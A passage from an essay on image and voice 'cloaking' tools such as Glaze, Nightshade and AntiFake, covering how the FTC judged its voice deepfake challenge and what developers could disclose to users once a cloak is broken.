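The last question, about how an entry would stay up to date and how easily "bad actors" could counter it, is the hardest for cloaks to satisfy. The rules noted that "the real test of a system is not whether you can break it" but whether such people can. Cloaks also do poorly on the second question, because each speaker has to process their own recordings.

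The winners listed in ID Tech Wire's *FTC Names Winners in Voice Deepfake Challenge* include a cloak called DeFake, Ning Zhang's proposal for adding distortions to voice samples, along with a detector of synthetic speech and a method for authenticating recordings as they are made. Zhang also co-developed AntiFake, which Fan and colleagues largely defeated in 2025. That doesn't show that DeFake would fail the same way, but it shows how quickly an answer to the third question can go out of date.

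The judges relied mainly on abstracts, optional videos and written explanations of up to ten pages. Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest to tell real voices* (2024) reports that they didn't test the entries under real-world conditions. That was reasonable for a contest that split $35,000 among its three main winners and also accepted ideas nobody had built yet. But the prize was not an assurance that the winning products work, although a prize from a consumer protection agency can look like one.

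### What tool makers could owe their users

The FTC's criteria are a useful starting point for what developers of cloaks should tell people. Developers could list the models and removal methods they have tested, with the date and result of the latest test, and say plainly that pictures published today may become readable later. An expiry date like the one on food would be misleading, because nobody can predict when a cloak will be broken. A single success rate wouldn't be enough for Glaze, because its effect varies so much between styles that an illustrator who works in flat colours needs the result for that style.

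Independent testers should run those tests. Outside teams broke Fawkes, Glaze and AntiFake, and the developers' own tests had missed weaknesses that already existed. Testers need permission to attack the tool and publish their findings, which developers could grant in the tool's licence. That permission would also reduce researchers' legal risk if courts ever decided that cloaks count as digital locks.

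Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the developers first and wait a few months before publishing, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. Waiting helps less with cloaks, because an update can't repair copies of pictures already published, and people keep publishing new ones with a tool the developers know is broken. It would be better to warn users at once that a method of defeating the cloak exists, and withhold the technical details until an update is ready.

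A warning is more useful if people know which of their files it concerns. The tool could store a list on the user's computer of every picture it has cloaked, with the version and settings used. It could then check that list against published notices. The woman might learn that a new method exposes the 14 pictures she cloaked in 2024 but not the later ones. She could take down the ones still online, ask archives to remove their copies and check that her written opt-outs cover them.

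Notices can also correct outdated advice. The artist Zakuga told Scientific American that she runs each picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, as Zhao recommends. Martin and colleagues later found signs that using both makes a picture easier to detect. Their test was small, but artists should know about it before spending hours on each image.

Consumer law already covers part of this. American companies may not make deceptive claims about what their products do, and the FTC has applied this rule to AI. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without adequate evidence that it performed like one. DoNotPay had also offered a cloak for face photographs, though the case wasn't about that. Free tools from universities probably fall outside most such rules, and strict duties could discourage researchers from releasing them at all. A voluntary standard seems more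 sensible for these tools. Publishing a dated test result and a warning when the protection breaks would take a research team little work compared with building the tool.
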